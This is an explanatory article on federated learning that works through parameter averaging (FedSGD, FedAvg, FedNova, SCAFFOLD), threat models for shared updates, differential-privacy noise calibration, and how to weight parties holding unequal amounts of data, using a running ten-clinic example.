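# Parameter averaging in multiparty learning: what shared updates reveal and what protecting them costs

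## How parties train one model by averaging parameters

In federated learning, several data owners train one machine-learning model while each keeps its own records. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model makes small errors on known examples. Each data owner, or party, may be a hospital, a bank or a single phone. The parties each do part of the training on their own computers and send the resulting parameters to a central server. The server averages them and sends the average back, and the parties start the next round of training from that average.

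The name "federated learning" comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, who wrote about training on phone data in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). What people type and photograph is useful for training keyboards and photo apps, but much of it is private, and it includes their passwords. Hospitals also have reason to train together without sharing records, because one hospital may see too few patients with a given disease to train a useful model, and European law treats health records as a special category of data. *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), by the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites work on brain tumours in which no single site held enough data and the hospitals trained together without moving it. Pooling the records with names removed could still put patients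 at risk because, as McMahan and colleagues point out, someone can join an "anonymized" dataset with other data.

The main reason to share parameters instead of records is to keep the records where they are. Saving bandwidth is a weaker reason, because the parameters can take up more space than the records. In one of McMahan and colleagues' experiments, each party held 600 small images, roughly half a megabyte, but uploaded 1,663,370 parameters, nearly 7 megabytes at four bytes each, every time it took part. An update (whatever a party sends in one round) cannot contain more information than the records behind it, and usually contains much less, but it can still leak information about them. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) note in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that the basic method has no formal privacy guarantee, and that a server can sometimes infer a training record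 from a party's gradient.

### One round, and two ways to run it

A round has four steps.

1. The server sends the current parameters to the parties taking part.
2. Each party trains on its own records, starting from those parameters.
3. Each party sends its update to the server.
4. The server averages the updates into new parameters.

The rounds repeat a fixed number of times, or until the model performs well enough.

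In symbols, let $w$ stand for the parameters, $n_k$ for the number of records that party $k$ holds, and $n$ for the total. The loss measures how wrong the model is on a record, and $F_k(w)$ is the average loss over party $k$'s records. The parties together want to minimise

$$f(w)=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w),$$

which is simply the average loss over all $n$ records, as if they lay in one place.

The plainest way to do this is FedSGD. Each party computes one gradient at the shared parameters, $g_k=\nabla F_k(w_t)$. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter grows. The server then takes one step downhill, of a size set by the learning rate $\eta$:

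$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}g_k.$$

In FedAvg, or federated averaging, the parties take the steps themselves. Each one starts from $w_t$, repeats $w^k\leftarrow w^k-\eta\nabla F_k(w^k)$ several times, usually on small batches of records, and sends the parameters it ends with, $w^k_{t+1}$. The server computes

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}w^k_{t+1}.$$

If every party takes exactly one step on its full dataset, the two methods coincide. Each party then sends $w_t-\eta g_k$, and because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to 1,

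$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(w_t-\eta g_k)=w_t-\eta\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}g_k.$$

So in this one case, averaging parameters is the same as averaging gradients. A server that knows $w_t$ and $\eta$ can therefore recover a party's gradient from that party's parameters by subtraction.

Suppose ten clinics hold 10,000 records in total. One has 5,500, eight have 550 each, and one has 100, so their proportional weights, $n_k/n$, are 0.55 for the largest, 0.055 for each of the eight, and 0.01 for the smallest. The model has a single parameter, currently 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradients are 1 at the largest clinic, 2 at each of the eight, and 10 at the smallest. The weighted gradient is 0.55 + 0.88 + 0.10 = 1.53, so FedSGD moves the parameter to 2 − 0.1 × 1.53 = 1.847. Under FedAvg with one full-batch step, the clinics send 1.9, 1.8 (eight times), and 1.0, and the weighted average is also 1.847.

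With more than one local step, the equality no longer holds, because each party takes its second step from its own parameters instead of the shared ones. Suppose two parties of equal size train a model with one parameter, $w$. Party A has loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, with its minimum at $w=1$. Party B has loss $\tfrac32(w+1)^2$, which is three times as steep and has its minimum at $w=-1$. The average of the two losses is lowest at $w=-0.5$, and FedSGD converges there. FedAvg with two local steps and a learning rate of 0.1 converges to about −0.457. B's first step takes it well towards its own minimum, so its gradient is smaller at the second step and B influences the average less than it does under FedSGD. With a learning rate of 0.01, FedAvg converges to about −0.496.

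Parties with more records also take more local steps per round. If each of the ten clinics makes one pass over its records per round in batches of 50, the largest takes 110 steps, the middle eight take 11 each, and the smallest takes 2.

Parties accept these distortions because local steps take little time compared with rounds of communication. McMahan and colleagues spread a standard set of handwritten digits over 100 parties, a tenth of which took part in each round, and counted the rounds a small image network needed to reach 99% accuracy. FedSGD needed 626 rounds, while FedAvg, with five local passes in batches of ten, needed 20. The gain shrank when most parties had examples of only two digits each, and FedSGD then needed 483 rounds and FedAvg 229. On this split, one FedAvg setting, with five full-batch steps, took 1,000 rounds, more than FedSGD. On lines from Shakespeare's plays, with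 one party per speaking role, FedAvg cut the count from 3,906 to 41. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each setting, which a real consortium could seldom do, but the differences are large enough to support the general point that extra local steps usually reduce the number of rounds.

Averaging also works better when the parties start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate small samples and averaged their parameters. The averaged network was far worse than either original when the two had started from different random values, but better than both when they had started from the same values. The server therefore begins every round by sending every party the same parameters.

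### Averaging once or every round

Parties could also train separately to the end and average only once. *Federated Learning* (2021) describes averaging schedules by the number of steps $E$ between averages, so one-shot averaging is the case $E=T$, where $T$ is the total number of training steps. In the toy example, one-shot averaging gives a poor answer. A alone reaches 1 and B alone reaches −1, so their average is 0, but the loss on everyone's data is lowest at −0.5.

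One-shot averaging has better theoretical guarantees when the parties' data are similar. *One-Shot Federated Learning* (2019) cites a known result that the method's error falls in proportion to $N^{-1/2}+m/N$, for $m$ parties and $N$ records in total. When $m\le\sqrt N$, the second term is no larger than the first, and the method roughly matches training on pooled data. Ten clinics with 10,000 records in total easily meet this condition, since $\sqrt N$ is 100. But McMahan and colleagues observe that such results generally assume parties with equal amounts of data drawn from the same population, and the ten clinics hold very unequal amounts. They add that even with similar data, the averaged model may in the worst case be no better than one party's own.

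Parties can train some simple models in a single round if they share sums computed from their records instead of parameters. Ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) depends on the records only through certain sums, which can be added exactly across parties. *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression* (2026) used this to get the same model as training on the pooled records in one round, with a mean squared error of 0.0100. FedAvg took about 100 rounds to come close and levelled off at 0.0102. Neural networks can't be reduced to such sums, so parties training them average parameters over many rounds, and each round sends more updates that someone could read.

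### A few organisations or millions of phones

The same equations apply in two different settings. Avent and colleagues put the usual number of parties at 2 to 100 when these are organisations ("cross-silo" training) and at up to ten billion when they are devices such as phones ("cross-device"). Organisations are nearly always online and can take part in every round, and the server can address each by name. A given phone will probably take part only once. A typical cross-device run picks 50 to 5,000 phones per round and lasts 500 to 10,000 rounds, and 5% or more of those picked drop out before finishing because a battery runs low or a connection fails.

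The ten clinics belong to the first kind. This makes the engineering easier but privacy in some ways harder to protect, because each clinic sends hundreds of updates computed from the same records, and each update is averaged with only nine others.

### What each observer sees

What an observer can learn depends first on which messages reach it. The table follows the scheme of Avent and colleagues.

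| Observer | What it sees | What it could do by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| The server | Every party's update in every round, and every average | Send out altered parameters, or average wrongly |
| Another party | The shared parameters in each round it joins, and its own updates | Send false updates |
| Someone with only the final model | The finished parameters, or just the model's answers to questions | Nothing during training, in which it has no part |

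It also depends on whether the observer follows the rules. An honest-but-curious observer follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) explains that this represents an attacker who can store and analyse everything that arrives at the server but cannot install new code there. A cheating observer, which most papers call malicious, also interferes with the training. The server or any party may be either kind. The distinction hardly matters for someone who holds only the final model, because they have no protocol to follow or break. The worst they can do is study the model for as long as they like.

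In practice the rows overlap. Each clinic receives the shared parameters every round, as well as the final model. Engineers who run the training may keep intermediate models from several runs, and can learn more from these than from the last one alone. Observers can also pool what they know. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) allows for parties that collude with one another and with the server, but requires that at least two stay honest. Two are needed because, even if secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates, nine colluding clinics could subtract their own updates and be left with the tenth's. With two honest clinics, they get only the sum of those two updates.

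Data protection authorities have drawn up similar lists. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU), asks organisations to assess the risk that an attacker observes gradients, follows the model's changes over time, sees a single party's update or manipulates the model. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) addressed the subject in June 2025, in the joint publication with the Spanish agency (AEPD). The two authorities warn against assuming that updates or the resulting models are anonymous, and say the organisation responsible should assess at the outset, case by case, whether they contain personal data. They mention the reconstruction of records and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). They judge the risk lower than that of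 exchanging whole datasets and expect reconstruction to succeed for only a fraction of the records, though they note that an attack's success depends on how the parties set up the training. They recommend combining federated learning with encryption, secure aggregation, isolated hardware or added noise, and regard none of these as sufficient alone. The publication is a factual description, not a policy position of the Supervisor.

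### Differential privacy and a noisy mean

A case-by-case judgement leaves open how much an observer could learn at most. Differential privacy (DP) puts a limit on it. It is a guarantee that adding, removing or replacing one unit of data changes the probabilities of a procedure's outputs only slightly. Formally, as Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, state it, a randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

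$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

If $\varepsilon=0.5$, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65. A result that has a 10% chance of appearing when the dataset contains a stranger's record instead of yours has at most a 16.5% chance, plus $\delta$, when it contains yours. The term $\delta$, often one in 100,000 or less, allows for rare outputs that break the ratio. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy.

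What DP protects depends on the unit by which two datasets differ. Under record-level DP the unit is one record, while under party-level DP it is everything one party holds, which for the largest clinic is 5,500 records. The guarantee also depends on how the datasets differ. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, distinguish replacing one record from adding or removing it, and note that the choice affects how much noise a procedure needs.

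Suppose the smallest clinic wants to publish one number, the average length of stay over its 100 records, with record-level DP and the replace-one rule. One patient who stayed for a year would shift that average by several days, so the clinic first limits each record's contribution by counting every stay above 10 days as 10. *Optimal Debiased Inference on Privatized Data via Indirect Estimation and Parametric Bootstrap* (2025) writes this as $\max\{\min\{x,U\},L\}$, with $L=0$ and $U=10$ here. Replacing one record can now move the average by at most 10/100 = 0.1 days. This is the sensitivity, $\Delta$, which is the most that one protected unit can change the quantity to which the clinic will add noise.

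The Gaussian mechanism then adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ in proportion to the sensitivity. The classical rule, which Sørensen and colleagues quote for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ below 1, is

$$\sigma>\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ this comes to 9.69 times the sensitivity, or 0.97 days. The rule is cautious. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) gives the sharper condition

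$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right)\le\delta,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$. Solving it numerically gives about 7.03 times the sensitivity, or 0.70 days, for the same guarantee. Pillutla and colleagues offer a way to picture this: telling the two datasets apart is then no easier than telling, from one draw, which of two bell curves it came from, when their centres lie a seventh of a standard deviation apart.

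An error of 0.7 days is large for an average that must lie between 0 and 10. If all ten clinics' records went into one average, the sensitivity would be 0.001 days and the noise 0.007, a hundredth as much. The cap also introduces bias. Counting a 45-day stay as 10 days lowers the small clinic's average by 0.35 days, and more data from similar patients would not remove that bias. Lowering the cap reduces the noise but increases the bias.

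The noise protects against people who see the average only after the clinic has added noise to it. Nothing they compute from the noisy average can weaken the guarantee, and the clinic can safely publish the cap and the amount of noise. The guarantee does not hold against anyone who sees the average before the noise is added, so in federated training the protection depends heavily on whether the parties or the server adds the noise.

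A gradient or an update is a vector, so the cap is a bound $C$ on its norm. Clipping replaces a gradient $g$ with $g\cdot\min(1,\,C/\lVert g\rVert)$. With $C=1$, a gradient of norm 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and keeps its direction, while one of norm 0.8 is unchanged. Adding or removing one clipped gradient changes a sum by at most $C$, but replacing one can change it by as much as $2C$ if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions. The same noise multiplier (the standard deviation of the noise divided by $C$) therefore gives weaker protection when the guarantee covers replacement than when it covers only addition or removal.

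## Choosing the weights when parties hold unequal amounts of data

The server's averaging weights determine which loss the parties minimise together. With proportional weights, it is the $f(w)$ of the previous section, the average loss over all records. With equal weights, it is the average over parties,

$$f_{\text{parties}}(w)=\frac1m\sum_k F_k(w).$$

Kang, Liu and Wang (2019), in *Weighted Distributed Differential Privacy ERM*, object to equal weights on the ground that they pay more attention to records in small datasets. (The weights also affect how much noise a differentially private run needs.)

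With proportional weights, each record at the ten clinics counts for 1/10,000 of the total. With equal weights, each clinic counts for a tenth, so a record counts for 1/1,000 at the smallest clinic, 1/5,500 at each of the middle eight, and 1/55,000 at the largest. A record at the smallest clinic therefore counts 55 times as much as one at the largest.

The two objectives can have quite different minima. In the one-parameter model of the previous section, the gradients at $w=2$ were 1 at the largest clinic, 2 at each of the middle eight and 10 at the smallest. Suppose each clinic's loss is $\tfrac12(w-e_k)^2$. Its gradient is then $w-e_k$, so the clinics' own minima are at 1, 0 and −8. The loss averaged over records is lowest at 0.55 × 1 + 0.44 × 0 + 0.01 × (−8) = 0.47, and the loss averaged over clinics is lowest at (1 + 0 − 8)/10 = −0.7. Most of the gap comes from the smallest clinic, whose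 contribution changes from −0.08 in the first average to −0.8 in the second.

The better objective depends on what the model is for. If it will serve new patients from each clinic in the same proportions as the existing records, proportional weights suit it. If each clinic will use it for its own patients, and the consortium cares equally about its performance at every clinic, equal weights suit it better.

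### Variance and the effective number of parties

The choice is easier when all the records come from the same population. The two objectives then differ only by chance, and the best weights are those that leave the least random error. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one record's gradient. The average gradient at party $k$ has variance $\sigma^2/n_k$, so a weighted average, with weights $p_k$ that add up to 1, has variance

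$$V=\sigma^2\sum_k\frac{p_k^2}{n_k}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$1=\Big(\sum_k \frac{p_k}{\sqrt{n_k}}\sqrt{n_k}\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_k\frac{p_k^2}{n_k}\Big)\Big(\sum_k n_k\Big),$$

so $V$ is at least $\sigma^2/n$. It reaches that value only when $p_k/\sqrt{n_k}$ is proportional to $\sqrt{n_k}$, which means $p_k=n_k/n$. Proportional weights therefore give the smallest possible variance, the same as pooling the records would.

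For the ten clinics this minimum is $\sigma^2/10{,}000$. Equal weights give about $\sigma^2/4{,}044$, which is equivalent to losing almost 6,000 records, and 40% of that variance comes from the smallest clinic. The largest clinic's variance on its own is $\sigma^2/5{,}500$. So if the clinics' data are alike, the largest gets a noisier gradient from an equally weighted average with the other nine than from its own records.

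Some errors, however, are as large at a big party as at a small one. Their effect on the average depends on the effective number of parties, $1/\sum_k p_k^2$, which is 10 with equal weights. With proportional weights, $\sum_k p_k^2$ = 0.55² + 8 × 0.055² + 0.01² = 0.3268, so the effective number is about 3.1.

One such error comes from training on small batches. If every clinic uses batches of 50, a step at the largest clinic is as noisy as a step at the smallest, and the noise in the average is $\sum_k p_k^2$ times the noise in one clinic's step. The convergence bound in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) includes this sum in the form $\sum_k p_k^2\sigma_k^2$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of a batch gradient at party $k$. Batch noise is a fairly mild problem, since a lower learning rate reduces it.

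Differences between clinics, such as scanners or coding habits, are harder to remove. Suppose the consortium wants a model for clinics in general, and each clinic's average gradient is off by a random amount with variance $s^2$, however many records it holds. The total variance is then $\sum_k p_k^2(\sigma^2/n_k+s^2)$, and the best weights are proportional to $1/(\sigma^2/n_k+s^2)$. These weights are proportional to $n_k$ when $s=0$ and approach equal weights as $s$ grows. For the ten clinics, equal weights give a lower variance than proportional ones once $s$ exceeds about 2.5% of $\sigma$. This low threshold applies only if the model is meant for other clinics too. If the aim is to fit these 10,000 records, the model should fit the differences between clinics as well.

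### How local training changes the weights

In FedSGD, the server's weights are the ones that count. In FedAvg, a party that takes more local steps moves further from the shared parameters, so it also has more influence on the average. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, worked out how much more. When the learning rate $\eta$ is small, the parameters barely move within a round, so party $k$ takes all its $\tau_k$ steps along nearly the same gradient $g_k$, and its parameters change by about $-\eta\tau_kg_k$. The server multiplies this by $p_k$. FedAvg therefore minimises $\sum_k\tilde p_kF_k$, with effective weights

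$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k\tau_k}{\sum_j p_j\tau_j}.$$

With batches of 50 and one pass over the records per round, the clinics take 110, 11 and 2 steps. The products $p_k\tau_k$ are 0.55 × 110 = 60.5 for the largest clinic, 0.055 × 11 = 0.605 for each of the middle eight, and 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 for the smallest, which add up to 65.36. The largest clinic therefore counts for 92.6%, each middle clinic for 0.93%, and the smallest for 0.03%. A clinic's size increases both its server weight and its number of steps, so one record at the largest clinic counts as much as 55 at the smallest. Equal weights under FedSGD instead give more influence to each record at the smallest clinic. In the one-parameter model, FedAvg moves toward 0.92 instead of 0.47.

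The largest clinic's share approaches 93% only as the learning rate becomes small. In the one-parameter model, $\tau$ local steps at learning rate $\eta$ cover a fraction $1-(1-\eta)^\tau$ of the distance to a clinic's own minimum, so a clinic that takes 110 steps may get close to its minimum early and move little in the remaining steps. The largest clinic's share falls to 89% at a learning rate of 0.01 and 64% at 0.1.

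Wang and colleagues' repair, called FedNova, is to divide each party's update by its number of steps before averaging. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in party $k$'s parameters during the round, the server computes

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\Big(\sum_j p_j\tau_j\Big)\sum_k p_k\frac{\Delta_k}{\tau_k}.$$

The first factor, 65.36 here, restores the usual length of a round's step. The method multiplies the largest clinic's update by 0.59, those of the middle clinics by 5.9, and that of the smallest by 32.7, then applies the usual proportional weights.

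In this example, the number of steps is proportional to the number of records, so $p_k/\tau_k$ is 0.005 for every clinic, and FedNova amounts to averaging the ten raw updates equally and multiplying the result by 3.27. So if every party makes one full pass per round, the server should average the updates equally to make each record count the same. A comparison of "equal" with "proportional" averaging is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many local steps the parties took.

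The parties could instead all take the same number of steps, which would leave the server's weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues object that fast parties would then have to wait for slow ones.

How much the wrong weights matter depends on how different the parties are. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient of the intended objective may never shrink to zero, however long the training lasts. Their bound on its squared length keeps a term $2\chi^2\kappa^2$, where $\kappa^2$ measures how far the parties' gradients differ and

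$$\chi^2=\sum_k\frac{(p_k-\tilde p_k)^2}{\tilde p_k}.$$

For the ten clinics $\chi^2$ is 2.27. If their losses were identical, $\kappa$ would be zero and the term would vanish.

Wang and colleagues tested the repair on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, which they split very unevenly among 16 parties. When each party made two passes over its own data per round, the parties took between 16 and 408 steps. After 100 rounds, FedAvg reached 60.7% accuracy and FedNova 66.3%. When each party made a random number of passes, between two and five, FedAvg reached 64.2% and FedNova 73.2%. The researchers tuned the learning rate for FedAvg and reused it for FedNova, so tuning does not explain the gain.

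### Drift when parties' data differ

Even if all parties take the same number of steps, FedAvg can miss the minimum, as it did in the previous section's example with two parties. Their losses were $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\tfrac32(w+1)^2$, with the lowest average at −0.5. For any small learning rate $\eta$ and two local steps each, FedAvg converges to

$$w=-\frac{1-2\eta}{2-2.5\eta},$$

which for small $\eta$ misses −0.5 by about $0.375\,\eta$. More steps make it worse: with ten local steps and a learning rate of 0.1, FedAvg converges to −0.197. At the true minimum, the first steps of the two parties cancel, but the later ones, which start from each party's own parameters, do not.

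Li and colleagues constructed a regression problem on which FedAvg, with $E$ local steps and a fixed learning rate $\eta$, ends at a distance of order $(E-1)\eta$ from the best solution. Each party computes its gradient on all its records, so the error does not come from batch noise. The parties can remove this error by lowering the learning rate during training.

Li and colleagues also proved that this works, under certain conditions. The losses must be smooth and strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with at least some minimum curvature, and the learning rate must fall in proportion to $1/t$ at step $t$. The expected excess of the average loss over its minimum then falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. The constant in front grows with

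$$B=\sum_k p_k^2\sigma_k^2+6L\Gamma+8(E-1)^2G^2,$$

where $L$ limits the curvature and $G$ the size of the gradients. $\Gamma$ is the lowest achievable average loss minus the average of the lowest losses that the parties could reach separately. In the example with two parties it is 0.75, because each party could reach zero alone but the best shared parameter leaves an average loss of 0.75.

The bound also implies that the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy falls and then rises as the parties take more local steps. Li and colleagues saw this pattern on datasets split unequally among the parties, but not on one split equally, and could not explain the exception. Their proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. It also assumes that every party takes the same number of local steps, so it does not rule out the unintended 93%.

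When only some parties take part in a round, the server can apply the weights in two ways. It can pick parties with probability $p_k$ and average them equally, or pick them uniformly and scale up their weights. With the second method, the total weight can vary widely between rounds when sizes are very unequal. If the server picked three of the ten clinics and multiplied their weights by 10/3, the total would be 2.2 when it picked the largest and two middle ones, and 0.55 when it picked three middle ones. Li and colleagues found that the second method was unstable on unequal data and that the first worked better.

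Lowering the learning rate slows training. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, correct the direction of the local steps instead. Each party $k$ keeps an estimate $c_k$ of its own gradient, the server keeps the average $c$ of these estimates, and each local step becomes

$$w^k\leftarrow w^k-\eta\,\big(g_k(w^k)-c_k+c\big).$$

In the two-party example, the gradients at −0.5 are −1.5 and 1.5, and their average is 0. Once the estimates have settled at these values, both corrected gradients are zero at −0.5, so both parties stay there however many steps they take. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the ideal correction in general as one that cancels the party's own gradient at the shared optimum.

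Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the number of rounds SCAFFOLD needs does not depend on how different the parties' data are. For FedAvg, they constructed problems on which the error after $R$ rounds is at least of order $1/R^2$, even when every party takes part and uses full gradients. SCAFFOLD requires parties to upload twice as much as in FedAvg and to keep $c_k$ between rounds, which is easy for a clinic but not for a phone that takes part once.

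Karimireddy and colleagues present SCAFFOLD for equal weights and equal step counts, and say that it extends easily to other weights. It is less clear whether the method can handle unequal step counts. In principle it can, since a party whose corrected gradient is zero does not move, however many steps it takes. But in simulations by Wang and colleagues, a closely related method sometimes diverged when step counts varied at random. In their CIFAR-10 test with random numbers of passes, a SCAFFOLD-type correction reached 74.7% accuracy both with and without FedNova's normalisation.

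### Averaging once at the end

If every party trains until it reaches its own minimum, extra steps change nothing, and the server's weights are again the ones that count. The classic analysis of averaging once at the end is by Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*. For $N$ records split equally among $m$ parties and drawn from one population, they proved that the mean squared error of the averaged parameters is of order

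$$\frac1N+\Big(\frac mN\Big)^2.$$

This is the previous section's bound in squared form. Its second term comes from bias. Parameters fitted to a small dataset tend to be off in the same direction at every party, and averaging does not cancel this shared error.

A rough calculation extends the theorem to unequal splits. If the bias at party $k$ is $b/n_k$ for some constant $b$, then proportional weights give a total bias of $\sum_k (n_k/n)(b/n_k)=mb/n$. For the ten clinics this is $b/1{,}000$, the same as for an equal split, while equal weights would make it about 2.5 times as large. But the approximation $b/n_k$ holds only when a party has a fair number of records per parameter, and the smallest clinic's 100 records may be too few for all but the simplest models.

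Zhang and colleagues also reduce the bias by having each party fit the model a second time on a random fraction $r$ of its records. The second fit has about $1/r$ times the bias of the first. If $\bar\theta_1$ and $\bar\theta_2$ are the averages of the first and second fits, then $(\bar\theta_1-r\bar\theta_2)/(1-r)$ removes most of the bias, and the second term of the error falls to order $(m/N)^3$.

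Zhang and colleagues give an example of the worst case with similar data, where averaging hardly helps. In it, the curvature of the loss jumps at the minimum, and the bias shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n_k}$. They regard this case as pathological, since ordinary linear and logistic regression meet their conditions. Averaging fails much more often because the parties' data differ, as in the example with two parties, and more records would not fix that.

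### The case for equal or capped weights

Proportional weights can produce a model that serves small parties badly. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) warns that when hospitals' datasets vary greatly in size, these weights may under-represent the smaller hospitals and bias the model towards the larger ones. In the overall objective for the ten clinics, a fall of only 0.018 in the largest clinic's average loss would offset a rise of 1 in the smallest clinic's.

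Proportional weights also depend on numbers that the parties report themselves. If the smallest clinic claimed 10,000 records instead of 100, its weight would rise from 1% to 50%. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller exaggeration in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*. In each round, ten of 100 parties trained on CIFAR-10 images, and one party reported three times its true number of records. Accuracy fell by 2.58 points under FedAvg and by 3.2 points under SCAFFOLD.

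Wu and colleagues propose estimating the true counts from the updates. Dividing a party's total movement by the learning rate and its average gradient gives roughly its number of steps, and multiplying by the batch size gives its number of records. Since the movement and gradient are vectors, the division needs an adjustment factor, which a small extra network at the party predicts and the server compares with values from its own trials. With this check, accuracy stayed close to that of an honest run. But the party itself supplies the factor and the gradient, and Wu and colleagues tested only a party that tripled its reported count, so a party that lied more carefully might still go undetected.

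If all parties have equal weight, a party gains nothing by misreporting how much data it holds. It could gain influence by registering under several names, but that is difficult in a consortium of known hospitals. Under any fixed weights, a party could also gain influence by sending an exaggerated update.

Capping the number of records that count towards a party's weight is a compromise. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) found that limiting the size of each party's dataset was also a simple and highly effective defence against the data-poisoning attacks it studied. In those attacks, compromised parties train on corrupted records to make the model worse, and the damage depends on how many such records they use. The experiments covered large populations of devices, where a single party matters little, so the result may not carry over to ten clinics.

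The table compares the weights for the ten clinics, using an example cap of 1,000 records. "Equivalent records" is the number of pooled records that would give the same variance if all the data came from one population.

| Weights | Largest | Each middle clinic | Smallest | Equivalent records | Effective number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 55% | 5.5% | 1% | 10,000 | 3.1 |
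| Capped at 1,000 records | 18.2% | 10% | 1.8% | 6,461 | 8.8 |
| Equal | 10% | 10% | 10% | 4,044 | 10 |
| Proportional, in effect after one local pass | 92.6% | 0.93% | 0.03% | 6,368 | 1.2 |

The cap raises the effective number of parties most of the way to ten and wastes fewer records than equal weights do. Equal weights waste records mostly because they give 10% of the total weight to a clinic with 100 records, which the cap avoids.

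The main argument against equal weights is that small parties also suffer from a noisy model. *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms* compared weightings for delirium prediction in eleven Austrian hospital networks. It measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Equal averaging gave 0.794, weighting by positive cases 0.843, and training on the pooled records 0.855. This shows that poor models from some hospitals can worsen an equal average. The comparison does not measure the effects of local steps or drift, because the hospitals averaged the predictions of separately trained models, not their parameters.

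### Experiments that vary size alone

In most real datasets, large and small parties also differ in their patients or equipment, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) isolated it by dividing one collection of brain scans among artificial parties, each with the same share of Alzheimer's patients. Training with eight parties of 100 scans each gave an AUC of 0.86, while training with one party of 450 scans and seven of 50 gave 0.90, averaged over ten runs. The difference mostly disappeared with more scans in total.

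The gain must come from local training, because if the parties took a single full-gradient step per round, the proportional average over the same 800 scans would be the same however the parties divided them. Kurian and colleagues suspect that the large party learns a better model, which then helps the small ones. The formula for effective weights would give the large party about 92% of the total weight if all parties made the same number of passes over their data, although the formula does not strictly cover the study's optimiser.

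*A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (Jimenez G., Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) varies sizes and labels separately among 30 parties. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg's accuracy was 65.8% with equal sizes and 66.0% with the most unequal ones, while unequal labels lowered it from 66.1% to 43.2%. The researchers conclude that unequal sizes do not affect the final model, but two of their four datasets do not fit this well. As sizes became more unequal, accuracy on a set of heart recordings rose from 58.2% to 64.2%, slightly above the 63.7% of pooled training, and accuracy on a forest-cover dataset fell from 95.0% to 90.7%. FedProx, a FedAvg variant that penalises parties for moving far from the shared parameters, kept 95.3% on the forest-cover data with the most unequal sizes. One large party dominating FedAvg's average could explain this, because Wang and colleagues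 show that the penalty brings the effective weights closer to the intended ones.

Unequal sizes also affect who gains from joining. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* compared shared models with each party's own. The largest party, in Haiti, had 13,456 patients and gained almost nothing, while two in Honduras, with 382 and 283, gained much more. The smaller parties still generally gained more when the records were resampled so that the parties differed only in size. But in the original data, the two Honduran parties gained very different amounts despite their similar sizes, so size was only part of the explanation.

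None of these three experiments compares equal with proportional weights. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) makes this comparison as a check on UPGrad, a more elaborate method of combining updates. On the Pets image dataset, equal weights raised accuracy over proportional ones by 1.37 points and did better in all ten runs, while UPGrad gained only 0.52. The parties held fairly similar amounts of data, with the smaller half receiving 43% of the proportional weight. If the parties made full local passes, differences in step counts could explain part of the gain, because equal averaging would then bring the effective weights closer to each party's share of the records. The original protocol dropped some of the parties' samples, and the researchers did not test whether the gain persists when the parties keep them all.

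A difference of a point or two is also small compared with the effects other choices can have. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026), on predicting deaths in hospital, found that most earlier comparisons in its field used fixed training settings and a single split of the data or cross-validation. One picked the round to report by its performance on the test data. A consortium choosing weights by experiment should therefore tune each option separately and repeat the runs.

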